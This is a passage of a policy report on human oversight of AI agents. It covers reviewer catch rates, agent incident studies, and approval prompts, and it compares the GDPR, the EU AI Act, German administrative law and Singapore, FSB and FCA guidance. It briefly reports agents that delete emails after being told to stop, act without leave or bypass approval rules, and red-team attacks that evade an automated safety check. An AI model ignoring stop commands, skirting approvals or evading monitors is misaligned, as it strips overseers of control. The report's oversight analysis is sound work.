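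There is some evidence that such experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies with strong automation bias had used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and had good reason to hurry. When specialists did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. Anthropic's paid testers resemble the online workers more than the specialists, so 13.6% is probably too low for professionals reviewing work in their own field. But a wrong suggestion still misled the radiologists, who were specialists doing a familiar task.

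There is little evidence from real workplaces on how well people catch agents' errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, observes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

### Review of official decisions

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend such oversight. Green argues that the policies assume, without testing it, that people can do the oversight expected of them, and that most research suggests they can't do it reliably.

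The policies may then make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that an official checks each result. When a decision turns out to be wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. A caseworker who signs off an AI agent's work on 200 files a day could be held responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of noticing.

Green's critique predates current agents and mostly concerns algorithms that score or recommend. Newer research on courts complicates it, because judges often don't defer to the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that several other studies also found frequent overrides.

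People who override an algorithm can replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. Only some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. In an earlier laboratory study cited in the review, people who saw an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people without it, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. They must have changed enough correct predictions to outweigh the errors they fixed. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might therefore help them catch more errors and still increase the total number of mistakes. The evidence on courts is also weak, since more than half of the 22 observational studies in one meta-analysis were rated at serious risk of bias.

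Green proposes that governments adopt "institutional oversight" rather than ban algorithms or let them decide alone. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human review works. It could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval of that justification. This would move the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the agency, which is better placed to test whether the review works.

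### Failures in deployed agents

Records of actual failures show what human involvement changes. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched 3,754 records in two public AI incident databases for cases involving agents. They checked each candidate against news reports and kept 695 in which a deployed agent failed in its dealings with a person. Their definition of an agent is broad and includes many chatbots.

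They sorted the failures into 12 types and recorded how autonomous the agent was at the time. At low autonomy (roughly levels 1 and 2), the user directed the work or took part in it and was involved in each of the agent's contributions. At high autonomy (roughly levels 3 to 5), the agent led, and the user only delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed almost perfectly on autonomy.

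Of the 695 incidents, 453 were at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy. All 12 types of failure occurred in both groups. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people, and 114 of these were at low autonomy, where a person was involved throughout. For example, an A$440,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte delivered to an Australian government department contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication.

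Autonomy made more difference to what people could do about a failure. At low autonomy, the failure was typically a wrong output, which somebody could in principle still correct. At high autonomy, it was more often an action the agent had already completed. In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but people had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these were at high autonomy, including the deletion at PocketOS. In another incident, a user saw an agent deleting her emails and told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the program, and by then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

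Agency also affected the outcome when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that could only report its findings would have returned a list.

The counts cover incidents that journalists and databases recorded, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so some of the differences may reflect newer products. The high-autonomy group also combines users who approved a plan beforehand with users who saw only a summary afterwards, so the study can't show how much approval helps.

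### Automated checks in place of approval

An automated check doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment it was far better than people at stopping dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research looked for the check's weaknesses by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were designed to defeat the check, so its miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

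A clearly dangerous command is easy for a model to catch, because the model can recognise that a command deletes a database without knowing anything about the customer's business. Rahman and colleagues' tests showed that general-purpose models are much worse at finding ordinary mistakes in an agent's work. An organisation could therefore reasonably use an automated check against destructive actions and still need people to catch errors of judgement.

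Combining human and AI review doesn't always work better than human review alone. In a second group in Yan's experiment, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions first, let eight proceed and referred ten to the user. The ten included all seven that went beyond the user's request, but users blocked only 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the group that decided on every action without the model's help. If the model had blocked the ten actions outright, it would have stopped all seven, but also three that the task required.

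*How Agents Ask for Permission* found that commercial agents often make users choose between answering many prompts and relying on an AI reviewer they can barely control. A regulated organisation has to account for what such a reviewer lets through, so it should be able to set some of the reviewer's rules. Claude Code, for example, lets customers list actions that its automated check must always refuse. But even a perfect check can't satisfy a law that requires a person to make the decision.

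### Fewer reviews, better placed

Defenders of human review can reply that the review in these cases was badly organised. Claude Code prompted developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Reid and colleagues call the general problem "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can examine and approval becomes a reflex. It can develop long before any visible failure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust.

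Many prompts also contain too little information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, which users turn on partly to escape constant prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products are just a raw command on one line. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

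One remedy is to ask people to approve the agent's plan instead of each step. People rejected 39% of plans in Claude Code, which suggests that they take such reviews seriously. Irreversible actions would still need separate review.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its testers did poorly. Examining one important change is different from answering the fifty-first prompt of a session. But Anthropic's experiment didn't measure how often engineers catch errors when they review a single important change, so the advice rests on judgement.

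Reducing the number of reviews isn't enough by itself. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. Participants in this group saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the prompts for actions beyond their request, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. They had chosen "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. The three groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why this one approved more.

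Reviewers need time and authority as well as information. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's observation that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. If an office's agents produce more cases, the office has to hire more reviewers or send a smaller share of the cases to review. A reviewer who has to defend every rejection to an impatient manager will probably reject fewer cases.

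An office can measure its catch rate by adapting Anthropic's method. It would insert known errors into the drafts reviewers see, record how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before the drafts become final. Seeing the results can also help reviewers improve. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next round, though practice may account for some of the gain. They targeted their checks better and interpreted the results more accurately, but didn't check more often.

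Even a small test with planted errors can be useful. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 11% and 33%. An office that had assumed a catch rate of 80% would know to restrict the agent's tools until the review improved.

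## Laws that reserve decisions for people

Several European rules require human involvement in decisions that have serious consequences for a person, however accurate the agent is. For these decisions, an office can't drop human review and restrict the agent's tools instead, even if its reviewers catch few errors. The table compares the rules and shows whether a nominal reviewer, who signs without examining the case, would satisfy each one.

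| Rule | Trigger | Scale it limits | Is a nominal reviewer enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person | Autonomy, and agency over sensitive data | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision | Autonomy, strictly only where the decision uses sensitive data | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk use | Autonomy, in proportion to the risk | No, but nobody has settled how to test this |
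| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Remote biometric identification | Autonomy, because two people must confirm | No |
| German Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | An administrative decision made with no official involved | Autonomy | The wording sets no minimum |

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them "similarly significantly". The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

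A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties, as when an authority withdraws a permit. The GDPR doesn't define "similarly significant", but its preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involvement. These decisions may leave an applicant without a loan or a job, even though the applicant loses no existing right.

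The agency scale doesn't measure this kind of effect. The deletion at PocketOS was agency level 5, but it wasn't a decision about a person. An agent that rejects a job applicant may change only a status field, which a recruiter could change back in seconds. That change is agency level 4 at most, yet Article 22 probably covers the rejection. An organisation therefore can't work out its duties under Article 22 from an agent's agency level alone.

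Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions in three cases: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, and when the person gives explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same rights, along with measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

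These exceptions let an agent decide at autonomy level 5, provided that a person is available afterwards. That protects people only while someone can still correct the decision. For example, an applicant gains little from successfully contesting a rejection after the job has gone to someone else.

The GDPR also limits agency. Even under an exception, an automated decision can't use especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. More generally, Article 25 requires organisations to process, by default, only the data they need for each purpose. An office would struggle to justify giving an agent access to every case file if each task needs only one.

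### When a score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* arose from a refused loan. SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness, had supplied negative information about a woman the Court calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

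The German court hearing the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that calculating the score was itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires, and the lender generally couldn't have given it because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

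Even if a customer makes the final choice, a supplier can't assume that its agent only gives advice. If the supplier's agent rates prospective tenants, and landlords nearly always reject those with low ratings, the rating is probably a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The ruling is less clear about an official who follows a recommendation from the office's own agent. The Court was concerned about a gap between two companies, but here one organisation makes both the recommendation and the final decision. The main question is whether the official contributes enough to the decision that it is not solely automated.

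*Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from the EU-funded project PANELFIT, cites 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities on what human intervention requires. When a person asks for it, the reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. The 2017 guidelines use much the same test to determine whether a decision was solely automated. A token gesture does not count as human involvement under that test, and neither would the signature of an official who approved an agent's decisions without opening the files.

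No rule sets how often a genuine reviewer should disagree with the agent, so an office would need to test its officials with planted errors, as described in the previous section, to show that they really review the cases.

### Changes in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a company can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The change would mainly help businesses such as online lenders. A benefits office would gain little, because it doesn't usually decide claims under a contract and would still need a law that authorises automation. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the existing article as still in force in the EU.

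The UK has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. For most data, an organisation may now make significant decisions by automated means alone if it informs people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions, close to the old prohibition, apply when the decision uses especially sensitive data. A UK lender can therefore let an agent refuse loans based on income and payment history without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions. If the agent also uses health data, the lender needs explicit consent or a ground in law.

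The UK rules treat a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so they still apply when the reviewer is only nominal. For most data, this matters less than in the EU, because the organisation can make the decision without a reviewer if it provides the safeguards.

In effect, the UK lets organisations move human involvement from before the decision to after it. People then review only the cases that somebody contests, so they can give each one more attention. But if an agent wrongly refuses 1,000 people and only 100 of them contest the decision, even perfect reviewers will leave 900 refusals uncorrected.

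### Which uses the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways, one of which is through the product it belongs to. The European Commission's *Article 6* covers AI systems that are products under EU safety law, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed this group by excluding components that only add convenience or improve performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

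If an office agent is high-risk, it is probably because of what it is used for. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as filtering job applications and evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits. The benefits entry covers evaluation as well as the final decision, so lowering an agent's autonomy doesn't by itself prevent it from being high-risk, even if it only advises an official.

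Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
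- It prepares for an assessment that is relevant to a listed use.

Under *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems*, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health or behaviour. An agent that assesses whether someone is poor enough for a benefit probably does this, so it would be high-risk even if it only prepared the case for an official.

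The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) judges whether the exemption applies. It must document that judgement before release and enter the system in a public EU database. The July amendment shortened the entry but kept both duties.

Some agents in a benefits office fall outside the listed use. The European Commission's examples include a system that uses anonymised data to suggest support services and pre-fill applications, and another that only recommends which body or official should assess a claim. The sorting agent described earlier, which sends incoming post to the responsible unit, would probably fall outside for the same reason as the second system, even if the post contained benefit claims.

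The law firm Freshfields reads the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) as largely preventing developers from avoiding the rules by splitting an agent into parts and calling most of them preparatory. A component can stay outside the rules only if it is genuinely separable, does procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose. A sub-agent that summarises a claimant's file for another sub-agent to assess would therefore probably be part of the high-risk system. The Commission released the draft for comment in May, so the final version could differ.

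### What Article 14 requires of oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely and remain aware of automation bias.

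For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. An agent at autonomy level 5 could comply if its supervisor can notice problems and correct them in time. Agency matters too, because some outputs can't be reversed, and a supervisor can't press a stop button in time to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds. An organisation that wants an agent to take such actions without approval would struggle to show that its oversight is effective. Article 14 therefore links agency and autonomy, as Safin and Balta do, although it sets no fixed limit on either scale.

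A reviewer in name only does not meet this standard. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The July amendment softened a separate duty on staff knowledge of AI. Organisations must take measures to support that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

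Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The reason given in the Act's preamble is that a wrong match can have serious consequences. If two reviewers would each accept 60% of false matches and they judge independently, both would accept only 36%. The second review helps less if that reviewer can see that the first has confirmed the match.

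According to the copy of the preamble published by the consultancy DATUREX, one of the two people checking a match may be the person operating the system, and automatic logs can be enough to record their checks. EU or national law can also waive the two-check requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

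None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, the date is now 2 August 2028. In the amendment, Parliament and the Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

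A system on the market before the relevant date does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly, although the original Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even if their design had not changed. Developers change agents often. Giving a read-only agent a tool that issues final decisions would probably count as a significant change, but moving to a newer version of the same model is harder to classify.

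### Full automation in German administrative law

Germany also restricts automated decisions by public authorities. Section 35a, added in 2017 to the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, VwVfG), allows an authority to issue an administrative act fully automatically only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Administrative acts are binding decisions in individual cases, such as permits and fee notices.

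An authority has discretion when the law says it "may" do something and lets it choose whether to. It has a margin of assessment when the law uses a term such as "suitable" and the courts leave part of the judgement to the authority. The amount of money involved doesn't affect whether a person must decide. An official must decide whether to waive a €10 fee if the waiver is discretionary, while an agent could award a large grant if a law permits automation and a fixed formula determines the result.

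Section 35a limits autonomy only at the point of decision. The agent can still collect documents, check them and draft the result, and section 35a doesn't limit its tools. The restriction applies however good the model is, because it depends on who has the choice under the law. The legislature can remove it by replacing the official's choice with fixed criteria, but the authority then loses flexibility in unusual cases.

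If an official decides each case, section 35a doesn't apply, and its wording sets no minimum for what the official must do. Nominal review is still legally risky when the decision is discretionary, because German courts treat a failure to exercise discretion as a legal error. An official who approves an agent's draft without considering alternatives has arguably failed to exercise discretion.

Tax and social security have their own procedural rules. The Social Code is looser than section 35a and allows full automation unless the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it.

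### A benefits agent in three versions

Suppose a German federal office pays a heating grant to low-income households under a law outside the Social Code. It plans to introduce an agent that will first draft decisions, then approve claims by itself, and finally also refuse them.

In the drafting version, the agent reads each application and proof of income and drafts a decision, which an official then approves or changes. The agent is at autonomy level 4, and at agency level 4 because it writes only drafts. Section 35a doesn't apply because an official makes the decision. Article 22 doesn't apply either, as long as the official examines the evidence and can depart from the draft.

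The AI Act would probably still classify this version as high-risk because the agent evaluates eligibility and almost certainly profiles the applicant, although drafting looks like a preparatory task. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that such systems can significantly affect people's livelihoods. The office would therefore need effective oversight from December 2027, even though an official signs every decision.

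In the next version, the agent approves clear claims and issues the payments, and officials handle the rest. For the claims it approves, the agent is now at level 5 for both autonomy and agency. Section 35a allows this only if a law permits it. The section also rules out automation if the grant depends on a discretionary finding of hardship, but not if every household below a set income receives €400.

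Article 22 also applies, because an approval has a legal effect even when it favours the applicant. The office needs a law that authorises automated decisions and provides safeguards. It could hardly rely on consent instead, since, according to the GDPR's preamble, people are unlikely to consent freely when a public authority has much more power than they do. The safeguards matter for approvals too, because an applicant who receives €200 instead of the €400 they are entitled to has, in effect, had half the claim refused.

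The third version also refuses claims. Article 22, the AI Act and section 35a don't treat refusals differently from approvals, so the requirements stay the same on paper, but the consequences are greater. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes benefit applicants as typically dependent on the support and in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities. If an official corrects a wrong refusal in April, the payment comes too late to heat the applicant's home in January. The safeguards would need to work quickly, and Article 14 would require stronger oversight because both risk and autonomy have increased.

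The office might stop at the second version and have officials make every refusal. The officials would then see only claims that the agent had declined to approve. If they refused nearly all of these without looking further, the agent would in effect be deciding refusals too. A safer design would present the evidence without a recommendation, include some clear approvals among the cases, and record how often officials disagree with the agent.

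### Why better models do not remove the requirement

A few parts of these rules can relax as models improve. Oversight under Article 14 must match the risk, so a more reliable system could justify lighter supervision. But Article 22 and section 35a contain no exception for accurate systems, and there are reasons for this that don't depend on average accuracy.

One reason laws reserve decisions for people is to give those affected a chance to contest them. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year, and a better model reduces wrongful refusals from 2% of claims to 0.2%. Each year, 200 people would still be wrongly refused, and each would need someone who can hear facts missing from the file and change the result. Another agent could hear the objection and might even judge it well, but the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention.

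Accountability is another reason for reserving decisions for people. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority then recovered money from them in a way that caused serious long-term damage. It argued that no person had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys a system and uses its output is responsible for the result.

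The Dutch case supports holding organisations responsible, but doesn't show that a person must review every decision. An authority can also be legally liable for a fully automated decision. Individual review helps only if the reviewer knows the reasons for the decision and can change it. Otherwise, as Green warned, the reviewer may just take the blame.

People also care about how an authority reaches a decision. Safin and Balta cite a 2025 study by Diebel and colleagues, which found that people consider a decision procedurally less fair when officials delegate it entirely to AI than when a person stays involved alongside the AI. The loss of perceived fairness reduced trust in the responsible official. Perceived fairness matters even when a decision is correct, because an authority depends on people accepting decisions that go against them.

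The chance to contest a decision is a stronger basis for permanent legal rules than perceived fairness, because its value doesn't depend on how people feel about AI. Those feelings may change as people become used to AI. A nominal reviewer might also make a procedure seem fairer without making it fairer, which could be worse than openly automating it.

### Rules built on knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues, lawyers at Queen Mary University of London working on a Microsoft-funded project, argue that much of this regulation will stop working for autonomous AI. They examined data protection law, the EU AI Act, and the UK's rules for online platforms and financial services. In their view, these regimes assume that an organisation can foresee and control the risks of its activities, that people make and carry out its decisions, and that it can explain afterwards what went wrong.

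Agents undermine each of these assumptions. The agent, not its user, chooses how to reach the goal. If asked for its reasons, it can give a plausible explanation that may not reflect what caused its action. The relevant knowledge is also split between the developer, who knows the model's weaknesses but not how a particular bank or office will use it, and the bank or office, which knows the use but may not know the weaknesses.

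The law can make this worse by discouraging organisations from looking for problems. If an organisation monitors its agent closely, regulators can use the evidence of failures to hold it responsible for not acting, while an organisation that monitors very little can plausibly claim that it didn't know. Reed and colleagues also expect the AI Act's detailed procedures to encourage box-ticking, since a regulator can verify that an organisation completed a test more easily than it can judge whether the test made the system safer.

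One proposal would keep regulation and extend it to the companies that develop and adapt AI systems, so that those who know about a risk have to share that knowledge or act on it. This could happen through contracts or by regulating suppliers directly. Its proponents acknowledge that suppliers would resist promising how an unpredictable agent will behave, and that rules from many countries could overlap or conflict.

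They also propose judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Professionals could then assess an agent's work much as they assess each other's. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Supervisors would monitor the agent while it runs, with access to its logs, clear routes for escalation and possibly the power to suspend it. Because people couldn't follow so much activity, AI systems would almost certainly do most of the supervising.

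This would address the low catch rates in the previous section better than adding more approval steps. But a standard based on human performance mainly addresses accuracy. An agent could refuse benefits as accurately as a good caseworker and still leave applicants without a person to hear their objections, so the standard could supplement Article 22 but not replace it. Supervisory AI may also miss the same errors as the agents it monitors, and someone has to be responsible for it.

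The argument about control is stronger for agents with broad tools than for those with narrow ones, because restricting an agent's tools still works when nobody can predict how it will reason. Reed and colleagues accept this point and conclude that organisations can't rely only on a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions, but must also use technical means to restrict what it can do.

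## When regulators ask for approval and when they ask for hard limits

Reed and colleagues conclude that reviewing an agent's decisions isn't enough, and technology and financial regulators have started to give organisations similar advice. Their guidance combines approval requirements with hard limits. An approval requirement lowers an agent's autonomy by making it wait for a person before certain actions, while a hard limit lowers its agency by making some actions impossible, whether or not anyone is watching. The choice between the two is easiest to study in payments and trading, where an organisation can calculate in advance how much money an agent could lose.

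### Singapore's two dimensions

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, updated to version 1.5 in May), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations of all kinds on deploying agents. It separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions it can take given its tools and its permissions on those tools. Action-space is close to agency, although IMDA lists access to sensitive data as a separate risk factor.

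In IMDA's example, one software engineering agent can search and read any file on its own but can't write anything or contact outside systems. Another can browse the web and change files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure, so it has a larger action-space but less autonomy than the first.

IMDA's idea of autonomy is broader than the one used in this report, as the words "or by following a fixed procedure" suggest. It covers how far people are involved, which IMDA grades in four steps adapted from Feng and colleagues. It also covers how much the instructions leave to the agent's judgement, as Anthropic's autonomy score does. An organisation should record the two separately, because a strict procedure makes an agent more predictable but doesn't give anyone a chance to catch its mistakes.

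IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Autonomy affects the likelihood, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. Reversibility affects the harm. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can easily move it, but an email to an outside party is harder to take back. IMDA therefore agrees with Anthropic about email, rather than with Safin and Balta. An action can also be hard to reverse because it creates obligations, as when an agent enters into a contract.

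This division is slightly misleading, because lower autonomy can also reduce the harm an error causes. A person watching an agent can sometimes limit the damage after an error as well as prevent the error.

### Where Singapore asks for approval

IMDA recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal matter
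- Irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- Actions that the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

Taken literally, the entry on irreversible actions would require a person to approve every email and every payment, and reviewers would soon face the kind of constant prompting that made Anthropic's testers careless. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee all of an agent's work at scale. In its description of a fairly autonomous agent, only critical steps need approval, such as a payment above a set amount. The thresholds therefore matter a great deal, and IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own.

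IMDA also advises on how to design approvals. Requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the reviewer may have to write a justification before approving or rejecting. Asking for a justification either way avoids the bias towards approval that Beck and colleagues found. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

To detect reviewers who approve everything, IMDA suggests tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect, but few overrides and quick responses could mean either that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is accurate. A test with planted errors can distinguish between the two.

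IMDA generally prefers that organisations write fixed rules where they can, rather than rely on the model. It recommends blocking a tool rather than telling the agent not to use it, and adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. On this view, approval partly makes up for limits that nobody can define precisely. The approval step also needs hard enforcement. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its prompt.

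Dayos, another of IMDA's case studies, combines both controls in an agent that handles its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the employee who made the request confirms, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
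| 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live systems, security and permissions | Nothing |

Dayos considers everything in the first row fully reversible, which seems optimistic for access requests. If the agent gives an employee access to the wrong files, the employee may be happy to confirm it, and the mistake might go unnoticed until the next audit, which could be two weeks away. Dayos can then withdraw the access, but the employee will still know whatever they read.

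### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final text

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has similar advice for banks and other financial firms. The June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggests that firms prohibit some actions by agents and require approval for others, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original scope.

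The draft is more specific about agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. A firm might require approval from one or two people for transactions above a certain value. It might also deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so a person has to execute each payment. The approval requirement lowers the agent's autonomy for large payments only, while denying access lowers its agency for all payments, because it can then prepare a payment but not make one.

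TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB is concerned agents could depart from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene. Requiring approval before a payment addresses this concern only for payments that are sent to a person for review.

The FSB published its final text on 15 October. It strengthened its advice on agents, partly because of comments on the draft and growing interest among firms, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should reflect the use's importance and risk, and the system's autonomy,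 complexity and explainability. The June draft already listed these factors, so the main addition is the request for explicit triggers.

A risk-based trigger for approval can be better than one based only on value. A €400 payment to a bank account the firm has never used may deserve more attention than the monthly €20,000 rent. A firm could require approval for any payment to a new recipient, whatever the amount, and let the rent go out automatically while the recipient and amount stay the same.

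The triggers also need updating. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final text's warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. For instance, a trigger for bank transfers would miss a payment the agent makes with a newly added company card.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it instead tells firms that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison had some use, since employees and agents both need an identity, limited access and a supervisor. But staff rules rely on people understanding what the rules are for. A clerk who may approve payments of up to €1,000 normally knows that splitting a €3,000 invoice into three payments defeats the purpose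 of the limit. An agent told to pay suppliers promptly might split the invoice as an efficient way to pay it.

### The UK's approach and the force of the guidance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has taken a less prescriptive approach. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, covers financial firms as well as technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. Its central demand, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, is that firms must show they understand how autonomous their systems are and what controls are needed to manage the risks "in real time and in stress situations".

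A firm would struggle to meet that demand with a weekly review of an agent's payments, because the money would already have gone. A limit inside the payment system works in real time, as does an approval step if somebody is available to give approval. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, which matters to a bank when the order comes from a customer's agent rather than its own.

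An increase in agency can also change which rules apply. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond providing information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some products may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. A company that adds a payment tool to a budgeting agent could therefore unintentionally start a regulated business.

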